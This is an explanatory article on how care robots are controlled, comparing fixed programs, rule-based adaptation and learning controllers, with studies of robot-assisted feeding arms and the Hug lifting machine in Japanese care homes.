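# Programmed robots and learning robots for physical care tasks

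## Fixed programs, trained controllers and robots that learn on the job

Care robots are machines that help older, ill or disabled people, or the people who look after them. Some only talk, remind or entertain. Physical care means help with eating, washing, dressing, using the toilet, getting out of bed and walking. Health professionals call most of these tasks activities of daily living, and judge how dependent someone is largely by which ones that person cannot do alone. The care recipient is the person the robot helps, and the carer is the paid worker or relative who would otherwise do the job and usually stays nearby.

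In *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care*, Nieto Agraz, Pfingsthorn and colleagues (2022) identified 133 robotic systems and described the setting as a triangle of patient, nurse and robot, in which the robot often moves the patient. Schneider, Brünett and colleagues (2024), who tried out a two-armed robot in two German hospitals, note in *HoLLiECares* that nursing tasks range from close physical contact to almost none.

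### From sensor to motor

Every such robot has a controller, the software that takes in sensor readings (camera images, joint angles, the force at the wrist) and sends commands to the motors. It usually works in layers, with an upper layer that determines where the arm should go next and lower layers that move it there. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe the usual arrangement in robots with trained controllers. The upper layer issues a target position 5 to 50 times a second. A servo loop, running up to 1,000 times a second, compares the target with the joint's actual position and converts the difference into a turning force, and an even faster loop sets the current in the motor. These lower loops are conventional controllers that engineers tune by hand, even when the upper layer is thoroughly trained.

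The lower layers matter in care because they affect how hard the robot pushes when it touches someone. The servo's force grows with the gap between target and position. If somebody's shoulder blocks the arm, the gap widens and the arm pushes harder, until something yields or a limit trips. A plain servo cannot distinguish a shoulder from a table edge. Engineers therefore make the arm give way like a spring, in hardware or in software. They also set a force limit, a measured force above which the robot must stop, whatever command its controller sends.

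### Four ways to bring a spoon to a mouth

Suppose the arm holds a full spoon and a person sits in front of it.

In a **fixed program**, people write the motions and rules beforehand, and use does not change them. An installer moves the arm to a point above the bowl, then to a point in front of the lips, and stores both. At mealtimes the arm moves through the stored points in order, and the person leans forward to meet the spoon. This requires no camera, and nobody has to type in coordinates. With ROBERT, a rehabilitation robot in the survey by Nieto Agraz and colleagues, the nurse records the exercise and sets the number of repetitions. The result is still a fixed program, though people sometimes call this "teaching" the robot, because it stays the same until someone records a new one.

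**Rule-based adaptation** adds a measurement and a written rule for using it. A camera finds the face, software works out where the mouth is, and the arm stops, say, five centimetres short of it. If the person shifts to the left, so does the stopping point. If she shifts back, the old motion returns exactly, because the robot has learned nothing in between. (The software that finds faces may well come from training on photographs. The step from face position to arm motion is still a rule that somebody wrote.)

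Some systems sit near the border. Wong, Thamrongaphichartkul and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives*, recorded one person scooping food and bringing the spoon up, once, and fitted the recording with a formula whose endpoint can move:

τż = α[β(g − y) − z] + A f(s)

Here y is the position and angle of the spoon, z its velocity scaled by the duration τ, and g the goal. The part in square brackets acts like a damped spring that draws the spoon towards g, and α and β set how firmly. The term f(s), which comes from the recording, bends the path into the shape of the human movement and fades to zero as the movement ends, so that the spoon still ends at g. The matrix A holds the distance from start to goal along each axis and scales the recorded shape to fit. The camera supplies the mouth position for g. Wong and colleagues point out that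 plain replay would limit the robot to the conditions of the recording. Data shaped this path, but a written rule sets where it ends and neither part changes with use, so for practical purposes it is a taught motion with rule-based adaptation at its end.

A **trained policy** replaces the written step with a controller learned from data, which maps what the robot senses to what it does. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes this as a learned mapping in place of manually designed rules. One way to get such a policy is imitation. People demonstrate the task many times, the recordings pair each sensor reading with the action taken at that moment, and training adjusts the policy until it produces similar actions from similar readings. The policy stops five centimetres short because the demonstrators did, without anyone writing that instruction. The weak point,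 which *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes, is that a small error changes what the camera shows next and can carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations barely cover. If a spoon drifts low, towards the chin, and no demonstrator ever came in low, the data contain no example of how to recover.

The other common way is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes higher-scoring actions more likely. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) calls the scoring formula a reward function; designers write it so that the behaviour they want scores well. Researchers start in simulation so that the robot doesn't make its early errors on a real person. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator for six care tasks, including feeding, dressing and bathing, with a reward based partly on a model of the person's abilities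 and preferences. In the follow-up, *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), training ran for 50,000 simulated trials of 20 seconds each, or about 278 hours in total, and every feeding trial started with the person's head at a new random angle.

If the makers then leave the controller unchanged once the robot is in use, it is a **frozen policy**. Zhang and Deng treat it as normal for developers to train a policy once, before deployment, and say that careless further training risks erasing what it could already do. A frozen policy still reacts, and may give a different motion for every tilt of the head, but it never gets better or worse with use.

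**Learning on the job** means changing the controller from the results of the robot's own work with the people it serves. After each spoonful, the robot could register whether the person took the food and adjust its approach towards what worked for them. A working example exists for an earlier step, getting the food onto a fork. In *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Gordon, Meng and colleagues, 2019), the robot chose among six motion primitives, which are short ready-made movements (here, six ways of pushing a fork into food). After each attempt, the researchers entered success or failure, and the robot updated its estimate of which movement suited that food. It settled on a good choice within about ten failures per new food. Only the last layer of its neural network changed. One variant also picked a movement at random now and then, since a robot that always repeats its best guess so far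 may never find a better one. Random tries are riskier with a utensil at someone's mouth than when picking up food from a plate.

Real systems mostly mix these designs. The feeding arm in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) moves between stored positions, which is fixed programming, and sets its stopping point from the detected face, which is rule-based adaptation. A frozen vision model outlines the piece of food that the user taps on a screen, and an online learner of the kind just described picks the fork motion. Behaviour trees, which are readable diagrams of steps and conditions, decide which action the robot runs next. Near the face, the arm stops if the force reaches 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. The user can also change how far from the mouth the fork stops, which is a setting and not learning,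 or control the arm directly (teleoperation). *Teach and Grow* (2026), a design for general-purpose robots, also combines trained policies and classical controllers in one system, and describes the classical ones as often the most reliable choice where engineers understand the local effect well. It is therefore more useful to ask which part of a care robot learned, from what, and whether it can still change than to ask whether the robot as a whole "learns".

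### The rule of thumb

A common rule of thumb gives repetitive, low-skill tasks to fixed programs and varied situations to learning. This is reasonable, because engineers can check a motion that repeats thoroughly once and then leave it alone, whereas nobody will ever write all the rules for some situations. Gordon and colleagues mention, for example, that a conventional grocery shop stocks more than 40,000 products, and that ripe and unripe banana slices can look alike but need different handling.

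It is a mistake to treat "repetitive" and "low-skill" as the same property. Skill is the training or judgement that employers think a job demands, while variation is how much the body, the objects and the room differ from one occasion to the next. Only variation bears directly on the choice of controller, and a job can be low in skill but high in variation, or the reverse.

Washing another person often counts as low-skill work, but it differs every time. The person may lie at a different angle, have an arm over the part that needs washing, be sore where the skin was fine yesterday, or pull away because the water is cold. *SPARCS* (2022), a framework for care robots whose developers consulted care recipients, lists bathing and dressing among the open problems. Joystick control, which others had thought workable for care robots, may not be feasible for many of these tasks. Dressing the lower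 body, usually on a bed, requires high lifting capacity and decisions based on incomplete information about the scene. The robot would also have to share the work with the care recipient and the carer, and how to divide it remains unsolved.

ROBERT is the reverse case, a skilled job that includes a task well suited to a fixed program. Choosing the right rehabilitation exercise for a patient takes professional training, but the robot takes over the repetition, which does not.

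The rule of thumb also omits rule-based adaptation, since it offers only two options. Sensors can measure much of the variation in a home, such as a moved chair or a higher table, and a simple rule can adjust for it. Learning is worth using where nobody can list the differences beforehand, or where no sensor reads them directly, as with the firmness of that banana.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

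The usual argument for a fixed program in care is that it is predictable. This can mean that the same input produces the same motion, or that people know what the motion will lead to, such as food reaching the mouth without anyone being hurt. A fixed program is predictable in the first sense, which is useful because testers can reproduce faults, but people may still be unable to predict the outcome.

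The feeding system of Wong and colleagues measures the mouth's position once, before the arm moves, and uses that value throughout. If the person then turns to answer a question, the spoon still goes to where the mouth was measured. *SPACE* (2026), a paper on training with data from many robots, reports that arms often move less than the command specifies. Nanavati and colleagues use the term "off-nominal" for any event in the person, the robot or the room that departs from the plan. Their list, drawn up with a man who could not feed himself, includes a coughing fit, a half-taken bite, food falling off the fork and a user drawn into conversation. In one home, the software was unchanged, but transport damage to a screw hole had slightly changed the camera's angle. An error of 0.05 radians (about three degrees) could put the fork 5 millimetres off centre, enough for food to roll away.

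A trained policy that responds to a moving head could repeat its motions less exactly than a fixed program and still get the food to the right place more often. But trained policies do not always respond. Zhang and Deng explain that many issue half a second to two seconds of motion from a single observation, and during that time only the servo reacts to a disturbance, by holding the commanded positions against it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes how some policies model a range of plausible actions. If the robot draws one at random from that range, even a frozen policy may produce different motions each time.

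| Design | Same input, same motion? | What the result in the room depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Yes | Whether the person, bowl and chair are where the installer assumed |
| Rule-based adaptation | Yes, for the same measurement | Whether the measurement is right, and still right when the arm arrives |
| Frozen policy | Usually; not if it draws its action at random from a range | Whether the training covered a situation like this one |
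| Learning on the job | Not necessarily from one week to the next | The original training and whatever the robot has picked up since |

### Why the products stayed simple

Around 1995 Joseph Engelberger, a pioneer of industrial robots, began urging research teams around the world to build an "Elderly Care Giver", a single machine to meet all the everyday needs of old people. *Robots responding to care needs?* (Van Aerschot and Parviainen, 2020) assessed the results 25 years later. The products on sale could do simple, repetitive tasks or hold a simple conversation. Care-O-bot, a German attempt from 1998, had no hands at first. It gained an arm in 2002, and its fourth generation, in 2014, went mainly to research institutions as a development platform. In 2017 manufacturers sold only slightly more than 6,400 assistance robots for disabled people worldwide.

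Van Aerschot and Parviainen attributed the shortage of robots for physical care mainly to problems in development and manufacturing, rather than to hostile users or ethical objections. The biggest problem was the lack of robotic limbs good enough for dressing, bathing and toileting. They also suspected, but had not tested, that safety criteria for health technology had discouraged designers from making robots that touch people, because those criteria treat any moving or lifting limb as a possible source of injury to a vulnerable person. Designers then turned to robots that entertain or perform narrow functions without direct contact. Physical care tasks also involve several connected steps. A bath includes undressing, rinsing, drying and dressing again, so a machine that can only sponge someone still needs a carer to do the rest.

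If the explanation is right, this market is only weak evidence for the rule of thumb that simple programs do the simple jobs, because poor hands and the risk of injury limit a trained arm as much as a programmed one. The finding also dates from 2020 and uses sales figures from 2017. In 2024, Schneider and colleagues still saw only a few very specialised robots in care, and grasping widely differing objects was still among their unsolved problems, though general-purpose robots have since gone on trial in care homes.

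## Feeding: taught motions and a fork that learns

Feeding is a good first test of the rule of thumb because companies already sell feeding robots that run fixed programs, and researchers have built an arm that learns on the job how to use its fork. In the six campus meals that Nanavati and colleagues recorded, people repeated the same movement from plate to mouth 14 to 31 times, but the food ranged from pizza to salmon to strawberries.

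### Feeders with a stored motion

A table-top feeder is a small robot arm that stands beside the food and runs a fixed program. The maker programs the scooping motions, and before the meal a carer sets where the spoon should stop in front of the eater's mouth. The eater presses a switch for each spoonful, and presses it again if the spoon comes up empty.

Obi and Neater Eater are two such machines. Nanavati and colleagues compared them with the arm they had built at the University of Washington. They took prices from makers' websites and catalogues, and used news articles when they couldn't find prices there.

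| | Obi | Neater Eater | University of Washington arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $8,625 | $6,500 | $50,000 |
| Finds pieces of food by camera | No | No | Yes |
| Finds the face by camera | No | No | Yes |
| Notices a collision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plans a path around obstacles | No | No | Yes |
| Lets the user adjust its motion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cheaper machines cannot see the food or the person. If the last peas have gathered on one side of the bowl, the stored scooping motion may miss them, and if the eater has slid down in the chair, the spoon stops too high. Somebody then has to push the peas back or reset where the spoon stops.

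Several companies sold table-top feeders over the past two decades. According to Nanavati and colleagues, all except Obi and Neater Eater are no longer sold, although studies had found that such machines improved users' mental and physical well-being. They suggest that the makers may have relied too heavily on fixed motions, which led to missed scoops, dropped food and strained necks. This can be only part of the explanation, because Obi and Neater Eater also use fixed motions. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) says a key reason for weak acceptance was that every feeder then on the market required the user to trigger each bite with a switch, which is hard for someone with a cognitive disability and awkward in company.

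A robot can also time the bites itself, and simple methods did fairly well in one small study. In *WAFFLE* (2025), 15 people tried three kinds of timing: a fixed interval, a rule that brought the next bite when the mouth opened, and an estimate from wearable sensors that held the fork back during chewing. When people ate alone, the mouth rule did as well as the sensors, with all 15 finding the timing appropriate under each, compared with 8 under the fixed interval. In company, the fixed interval did as well as the sensors (13 of 15 each). The mouth rule dropped to 11, perhaps because people also open their mouths to talk, though a difference of two people could easily be chance.

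### One bite, step by step

Someone has to set up the University of Washington arm and cut the food into bite-sized pieces. The user then controls the feeding from a web page on a phone, tablet or laptop, using their usual input method, such as a stylus, voice control or a joystick held in the mouth.

The arm first moves above the plate and sends the user a live picture from the camera on its wrist. The user taps a piece of food. Segment Anything, a general-purpose vision model that outlines objects, generates three possible outlines around that point, and the user picks one or taps again. Meanwhile, the software measures the height of the table from a ring around the plate and adapts to it using ordinary rules, so a higher or lower table does not require a new program.

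Next the software chooses one of seven fork movements. In each, the fork enters the food at a certain angle, moves inside it, and lifts. Three of the movements come from earlier research and differ in how far the fork tilts on the way in. Three more add a backward tilt on the way up, which can stop a heavy piece from sliding off. The seventh comes from recordings of people using a fork.

The arm then goes to a resting position and waits. If the fork is empty, the user sends it back to the plate. Otherwise the arm moves to where the camera can see the user's face, the software locates the mouth, and the fork travels there in a straight line. The fork stays there until the user sends it away.

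Users can let the arm skip some of the waiting, for example by having it detect whether there is food on the fork. The software compares each new depth image with the stored shape of the bare fork, and a small trained model converts the difference into a probability that food is there. If the probability stays at about 0.75 or higher for three seconds, the arm continues towards the person. If it stays at about 0.25 or lower, the arm returns to the plate. Otherwise, the arm waits for the user. Programmed thresholds therefore determine when the arm can act on the trained model's output without the user's input.

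### Estimated success plus a bonus for doubt

Learning on the job comes in at the choice among the seven movements. The rule, LinUCB (short for "linear upper confidence bound"), gives each movement a score and runs the one with the highest:

score = θ·x + α√(xᵀM⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers that a vision network produces from the picture of the bite. Each movement has its own weights θ, which turn x into an estimate of how likely the movement is to succeed. M accumulates the pictures on which the robot has already tried the movement, so the square root shrinks as the robot gains experience with similar-looking food. The square root acts as a bonus for uncertainty, and α sets how much it counts.

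With a single food the formula becomes simple enough to work by hand. If a movement has succeeded s times in n tries, its score is

s/(n + λ) + α/√(n + λ)

where λ is the starting value of M, commonly 1. Let α be 1 too. Movement A has picked up the food in 6 of 8 tries, so it scores 6/9 + 1/√9 = 0.67 + 0.33 = 1.00. Movement B has had one try, which succeeded, and scores 1/2 + 1/√2 = 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21. The robot tries B, even though A has far more evidence behind it. If B fails, its score falls to 1/3 + 1/√3 = 0.91 and the robot returns to A. Two failures of A in a row would then bring B back. If B succeeds, its score rises to 1.24 and the robot stays with it.

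Given the same picture and the same record of past tries, LinUCB makes the same choice (ties aside), but the record changes from meal to meal. Somebody has to set α and λ beforehand, and those numbers affect how often the robot experiments. Gordon and colleagues chose α = 0.01 and λ = 100 for their robot after trials in simulation. With these values, the one-food sum would favour A by 0.057 to 0.011. The comparison is loose, since their x held 2,048 numbers, but it shows that different settings can lead to opposite choices from the same evidence.

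When an attempt fails, the fork comes up empty or the piece breaks or rolls away, and the eater waits about another minute for the next attempt at the speed of the laboratory tests. Gordon and colleagues concede that the number of failures they saw might be too many for a single meal, but argue that the robot has to go through them only once for each new food. That is a fair argument for someone who keeps the robot for years, but it is less reassuring on the first evening, particularly if nobody is in the room to replace the food.

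### From banana slices to fourteen foods

The case for learning began with a frozen network that Gordon and colleagues used to choose fork movements from pictures. Collecting its training data had taken about 81 hours of supervision. They left out one food at a time, retrained the network, and used the recorded tries to estimate how well it would handle the missing food. For banana, it did worse than choosing at random. Banana slices stay on the fork best if it goes in tilted, whereas most of the other foods favoured a different angle. More examples of the other foods did not help, and they made the results for banana worse.

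They then let the real robot learn. In one test it started with no record of earlier tries and was given apple, banana and grape in turn, 20 times each. It failed 10 to 15 of the 60 tries, depending on the learning rule. In a harder test the robot started with the record of about 8,000 tries on other foods and was given only banana. A rule that always picked the movement with the best estimate did poorly, because it kept choosing movements that had worked on other foods. LinUCB did better because its bonus was larger for food that looked unfamiliar. When the robot was given grapes again after 20 tries with banana, it still handled them as before.

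Nobody ate in these tests, and the researchers gave the robot help it would not have in a home. They discarded any attempt in which fewer than two of the fork's four tines touched the food because of a camera or path-planning error. A robot on its own would need some way to detect such errors, or it would count them as failures of a movement that might have worked.

Six movements were too few for a normal diet, and the fixed scoops on commercial feeders also had problems. A study of the Bestic feeder, for example, had found that it pushed food off the plate. In *Towards General Single-Utensil Food Acquisition with Human-Informed Actions* (2023), Gordon, Nanavati and colleagues therefore studied how people eat. A man with paralysis of all four limbs had his carer photograph everything he ate for a week, and the researchers chose 13 foods from the photographs. Nine people without disabilities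 picked up these foods with a fork and offered them to a mechanical mouth while cameras and sensors recorded the fork. The researchers described each movement with 26 numbers, such as angles, speeds and force thresholds. They then sorted 407 movements into clusters, which gave them eleven typical movements, including wiggles and scoops.

They tried these eleven movements and three older stabbing movements ten times each on 14 foods, for a total of 1,960 tries over about 33 hours. With the best of the eleven for each food, the robot succeeded in 94.6% of tries. Thirteen foods reached at least 90%, and single spinach leaves reached 70%. The older movements could not pick up spinach or jelly at all. The 94.6% is probably slightly too high, because each result came from only ten tries, and choosing the best of eleven favors results that were high partly by chance.

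In the learning test that followed, LinUCB had to find a good movement for each of the 14 foods, with one try per food in each round. This time it also used force-sensor readings to update its estimates after each try. The robot picked up half of the foods in the first round. It had reached 80%, the success rate the researchers assume users need, by the eighth round, and it passed 90% in the thirteenth. The researchers had planned to stop at the first round above 90%, which means at least 13 successes with 14 foods, so one good round could end the test. They marked the food's position by hand, and again nobody was eating.

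Gordon and colleagues estimate that, at about a minute per try, the robot could learn two to four new foods in a half-hour meal. In the full laboratory test, each food took 140 tries, which would be well over two hours at that rate. Being able to learn a new food during a meal is the best argument for learning in feeding, but it doesn't apply to foods that somebody has already tested. For those, a written table ("banana: tilt the fork") would give the right movement at the first bite, without putting the eater through failed tries. The learner also settled on the same movement for many of the foods. The main results include no run with learning switched off, so they don't show how well a robot would do if it always used that movement.

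### Limits outside the learner's reach

On the arm that Nanavati and colleagues used outside the laboratory, learning can change only which of the seven movements the fork makes at the plate, not how the fork approaches a person.

The controllers limit the fork's force to 1 newton near the face, about 50 newtons in the food (the weight of five kilograms), and 4 newtons everywhere else. The limit in food has to be high because a fork that stopped at 1 newton would barely pierce a carrot. The older stabbing movements pushed with up to 15 newtons. The parts of each movement also have lower thresholds, and at the plate, reaching one can make the arm stop pushing and start the next part.

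A separate program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the emergency button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm stops if no "all clear" arrives for half a second. For most of the campus meals the fork could approach the mouth at up to 12 centimetres a second, so it could travel six centimetres in that time. Keeping these checks in one small program makes them easier to verify, and they apply whichever movement the learner has chosen. During one participant's meal the force sensor lost its wireless connection three times, and each time the arm stopped at once.

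Safety limits can interrupt a meal. During another participant's meal, the fork missed the food and stayed pressed against the plate. The sensor measured a force above the limit, so the arm did not carry out any further commands until a researcher lifted it by hand. The researchers later added a rule that raises the arm by a centimetre after such a failure.

The most alarming movements on campus came from the path planner, a conventional program with no trained parts that builds the arm's route between positions out of randomly sampled arm positions. Twice it produced a very large swing. One time, the eater pressed the emergency button and the arm stopped immediately. The other time, a researcher pressed the button but it failed to register, and a second researcher had to shut down the controllers. The team then replaced a worn adapter on the button and made the software reject any path that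 turned the joints too far. At the next participant's meal, that rule rejected the only path the planner could find in the time allowed, and a researcher had to relax it so the meal could continue.

### Six meals on campus, with learning switched off

Five people with motor impairments took part in the campus study, along with a man with quadriplegia who had helped design the system and co-wrote the study. They ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. The arm picked up the food in 137 of 182 tries, with success rates from 65 to 88% depending on the person. Once it had a bite, it stopped where the person could eat it 94% of the time for one participant and 100% of the time for the others.

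Nanavati and colleagues had switched learning off to make the arm more reliable, so these figures come from a fork that made the same movement throughout, with one exception. A participant who kept losing his strawberries asked for a different movement, and the researchers restarted the program with a vertical stab, which tends to work better on them. Over the whole meal he still got only 4 strawberries in 17 tries. LinUCB is meant to find changes like the one he requested without being asked. For another participant, the fixed movement picked up all 25 pieces of chicken and potato.

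Learning would not have prevented many of the misses. The bolts in one finger of the gripper had worked loose, so the fork sat off-centre. The software misjudged the depth of pizza pieces that were partly hidden behind the fork. Twice it outlined two pieces as one, and the fork went down between them. Other misses did depend on the movement, as when the fork nudged a cauliflower floret aside because the curve of the tines matched the curve of the food. Every laboratory test used learning but none of the campus meals did, so its benefit to an eater has not been measured.

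Whether the arm picked up enough depends on how the benchmark is calculated. An earlier survey of users published a figure of 70%, but Nanavati and colleagues averaged its raw answers differently and got 80%. The arm reached 80% in one of the six meals and 70% in four.

Slowness bothered people more, and four of the five participants said developers should improve speed first. The median bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, against 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The slowest participant worked the web page by voice, which he could not do while chewing or while others were talking. Usability grades ran from F to A+. The F came from a man who can already feed himself with a custom-made fork holder and thought the robot would suit others better. Researchers stepped in 24 times over the six meals, sometimes just to move a plate. Most participants felt confident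 they would remain safe, though six meals are far too few to show that serious harm is rare.

### Ten meals in one home

The co-author with quadriplegia then used the arm in his own home for five days, two meals a day. He spends alternate days in bed and in a wheelchair, so the height of the plate, the tilt of his body and the light kept changing. He fed himself all ten meals. The arm picked up at least 80% of the bites on its own in five meals, and delivered at least 80% on its own in six. For the rest he mixed in teleoperation. An occupational therapist judged that his independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", which means a carer stands by and helps now and then. The learner appears to have been running again at home, but Nanavati and colleagues report no result for it.

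They think the meals succeeded because users who can adjust the robot and take over from it can overcome a great many off-nominal events, and they admit that they underestimated how often this would be necessary. At one meal, reflections on the man's forehead misled the face detector, so he had his carer put a cap on him. In other light he did not trust the detector near his eyes and steered the fork to his mouth himself. At first this took a tiring series of small commands. He then moved the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his lips, and after that he needed only one button. At the plate he sometimes let the arm travel to the food, paused it, and steered it the rest of the way himself.

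The explanation fits what happened and accounts for how an arm that often missed could still get someone through whole meals. But it rests on a single user, who had inside knowledge of the system and had researchers in the room at every meal. The takeover also did not widen his choice of food. Ramen, which he likes, was difficult to pick up with a fork that stabs, and one carer thought the robot limited his diet too much. His carers said they would feed him themselves when in a rush. He could eat while watching television but not while working, because the arm took too much of his attention. Even so, he called it "weirdly empowering" to eat more slowly without getting frustrated at how someone else was feeding him.

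### Changing the robot in ordinary words

He adjusted his robot through menus of settings. The robot in *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lets people do this in ordinary language. It changes tools to feed, give a drink or wipe the mouth, takes commands from a web page, head gestures or buttons, and runs on behaviour trees with adjustable values. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), the user speaks or types a preference, and GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, turns it into a structured change to the tree. Someone might ask for a drink after every third bite. The language model only edits a plan that people can read, within what the tree allows, and the tree runs the arm.

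This differs from learning from experience because the robot changes its behavior in response to a request, not to how earlier bites turned out. It will not discover by itself that banana needs a tilted fork, but the eater doesn't have to sit through failed attempts if they can say what they want.

Jenamani and colleagues checked the system against the wishes that care recipients had expressed in an earlier study, and it could meet more of them than a system with a fixed list of options. Two care recipients, both of whom had helped to develop it, then ate three meals each with it at home, and an occupational therapist who had never seen it tried it. All three adapted it to their needs. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* treats the therapist's session as validating the system's adaptability and safety, but one person's session is limited evidence for that. The study shows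 that people can make such changes during real meals. Measuring how often the language model gets a request wrong would take many more meals.

### Rules that depend on the room

A feeding arm can carry out its program perfectly and still block the television or reach across the table just as somebody else does. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cornell University system that does not change the robot's basic skills but adjusts the limits on them to suit the situation.

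Cameras supply a map of the room, the people, the robot and whatever tool it is holding. Engineers write the hard limits in advance, such as a minimum distance from a person, and the robot must never break them. A language model adds soft limits for the occasion. If the person is watching television, for example, the arm should stay out of the line of sight and move slowly. Each limit becomes a quantity h that is positive as long as all is well. For a minimum distance, h is the actual distance minus the minimum, and the controller must satisfy

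rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

in the simplest version, with k a constant. Suppose the minimum is 10 centimetres and k is 1 per second. At 30 centimetres from the person the arm may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second, at 15 centimetres only at 5, and at 10 centimetres it may come no closer. Many times a second, the software looks for the motion closest to what the skill asked for that still respects every hard limit. It can relax a soft limit if it has to, at a penalty. A spoon obviously cannot keep its distance for the last part of a bite, so there the robot switches to a controller that yields to contact and stops above a set force.

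Wu and colleagues tested this in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and lifts. Three outside annotators had marked which limits should apply. The robot respected all of them 96% of the time when the simulated person ate in front of the television, and 90% of the time at a shared table. With the same skills but without the added limits, the figures were 35% and 36%. Another system, with only a fixed set of safety limits written in advance, reached 42% in both settings. This is a real weakness of fixed programs, but the new system was built to do well on this score, which counts both blocking the television and approaching dangerously as failures.

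The language model also made mistakes, even with a perfect map of the room. It missed about 5% of the limits that applied in feeding, and about 9% of those it proposed were wrong. It lists the limits once before each skill begins, which takes about two seconds. After that, the robot tracks people as they move but applies only the limits already on the list. These limits don't protect anyone the cameras miss.

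In the real-world part of the study, five people aged 20 to 26 tried each scenario. At a shared table, with two different robot arms, they rated the robot safer, more appropriate and more satisfying with the added limits than without them. Ratings from so few young adults are weak evidence of how a frail person would feel with a fork coming towards them.

This system does not learn from the meals it serves, and the researchers did not compare it with a trained policy for feeding. They consider such policies immature, because the people who most need care appear least in the training data, and collecting more data would mean letting robots make mistakes on them. For feeding, they reused existing skills from FEAST. They trained a policy for cutting and peeling food from 300 demonstrations, since a robot can practise those tasks on vegetables.

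## Lifting people and training them to walk

A lifting machine has to carry much of a person's weight, so it cannot stop at the slightest resistance, as a feeding arm can near the mouth. A walking trainer moves a patient's legs through hundreds of steps in a session. The people using these machines differ in weight, stiffness and how much of the work they can still do, although by the rule of thumb a fixed program should suit both machines, because engineers can plan their paths in advance and the movement hardly changes between repetitions.

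### How Hug stands a person up

Hug is a lifting machine from the Japanese company Fuji Corporation. It moves someone from one seat to another, for example from a wheelchair to the toilet, and can hold them upright while a carer changes their clothes. It has a footplate, a knee pad, a padded support for the chest and belly, and two soft arms.

*Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022), a study in Japanese nursing homes, describes the procedure. The carer puts the person's feet on the plate and brings the machine close until the pad touches their knees. The carer uses a pair of buttons to lower the support until it lightly touches the thighs, then slides the soft arms under the person's armpits. The person holds the handles, and the carer presses "Stand up".

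Two motors then run a preset motion. The arms tilt the person's chest forward while the main shaft sinks, so the chest moves forward without rising. The buttocks lift off the seat as the body pivots about the knees. The arms keep turning and the shaft rises, bringing the person to a standing position. The carer wheels the machine to the new seat and presses "Sit down", which runs the motion in reverse. According to the manual, carers must not use the machine for longer trips, such as along a corridor from one room to another.

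The machine can follow the same path for people of different sizes because the carer positions each person to fit it beforehand. The most important step is getting the chest and belly properly onto the support, so that the person's weight shifts forward with the machine. Carers who were new to Hug had still not mastered this after six weeks. A pressure sensor in the support might detect this mistake if a written rule blocked the "Stand up" button until the support carried enough weight, but this would be rule-based adaptation at most.

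Other limits come from the machine's shape, and a better controller would not remove them. Hug holds people only from the front, so it is unsuitable for anyone who cannot stay sitting up. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) presents a research machine for a wider range of patients. Staff can rearrange its parts and change the values in its force controller to help one patient practise standing up or to move another who can barely take part.

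### Slower than lifting by hand

The Hug study compared a home that had used the machine daily for more than two years with one that had just received it. At the home new to the machine, a trainer from the manufacturer gave the manager and several carers an hour of practice. A transfer there took 4.6 minutes on average in the second week and 3.0 in the fifth. At the experienced home it took 1.5 minutes, or about 2.4 including the time to fetch the machine from the corridor and return it. Lifting someone by hand usually takes less than a minute.

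In the second week, carers at the new home used Hug for only 13 of each resident's 74 transfers, and six of those took more than one carer. By the fifth week they used it for about 30% of transfers. Carers at the experienced home used it for 60 of 62 transfers, nearly always working alone.

Even experienced staff spend at least 87 minutes a week longer on 62 transfers with Hug than on lifting the same resident by hand. Most of that difference disappears if the resident is heavy enough to need two carers for a manual lift, because one carer can do the transfer with Hug. The experienced carers also reported that one Hug could serve only three or four people during the busy hours after waking and after lunch.

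These times and counts come from five residents, two at the new home and three at the experienced one. The comparison also favours Hug, because the experienced home had kept it for two years, and homes that gave up on it could not be in that group.

*Relatives and Robots*, an interview on the website of AAGE, an association for the anthropology of ageing, describes the seven months that anthropologist James Wright spent at a care home he calls Sakura. He first observed how staff worked without robots, then followed the arrival of a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper. More than 80% of the care workers reported back pain, so Hug's backers expected them to welcome it. But the workers rejected it, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one thought Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage".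 Staff also had to move, clean, update and store the robots.

Hundt (2024) recounts in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, that the home eventually sent its robots back. The same staff used tablets for their records and later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the robots' return.

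Hundt cautions that carers' opinions of a robot can differ from how much residents benefit from it. He thinks Wright's descriptions of the residents suggest that Paro did better than the staff believed. The same applies to Hug, since a carer may find it disrespectful when the person being lifted does not, or the reverse. The team that timed Hug had earlier counted about 2.4 times as many spoken exchanges between carer and resident in Hug transfers as in lifts by hand, and took this as a sign of better care. But a Hug transfer takes more than twice as long, so they may have talked at about the same rate.

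### Subsidies and unused lifts

Sakura's preference for lifting by hand was common. In a 2014 survey cited in the Hug study, only 14.7% of Japanese long-term care facilities had floor or ceiling lifts, and only a fifth of those, or about 3% of all facilities, used them every day. Most of these lifts were conventional, so the reluctance to use lifts began before robots arrived.

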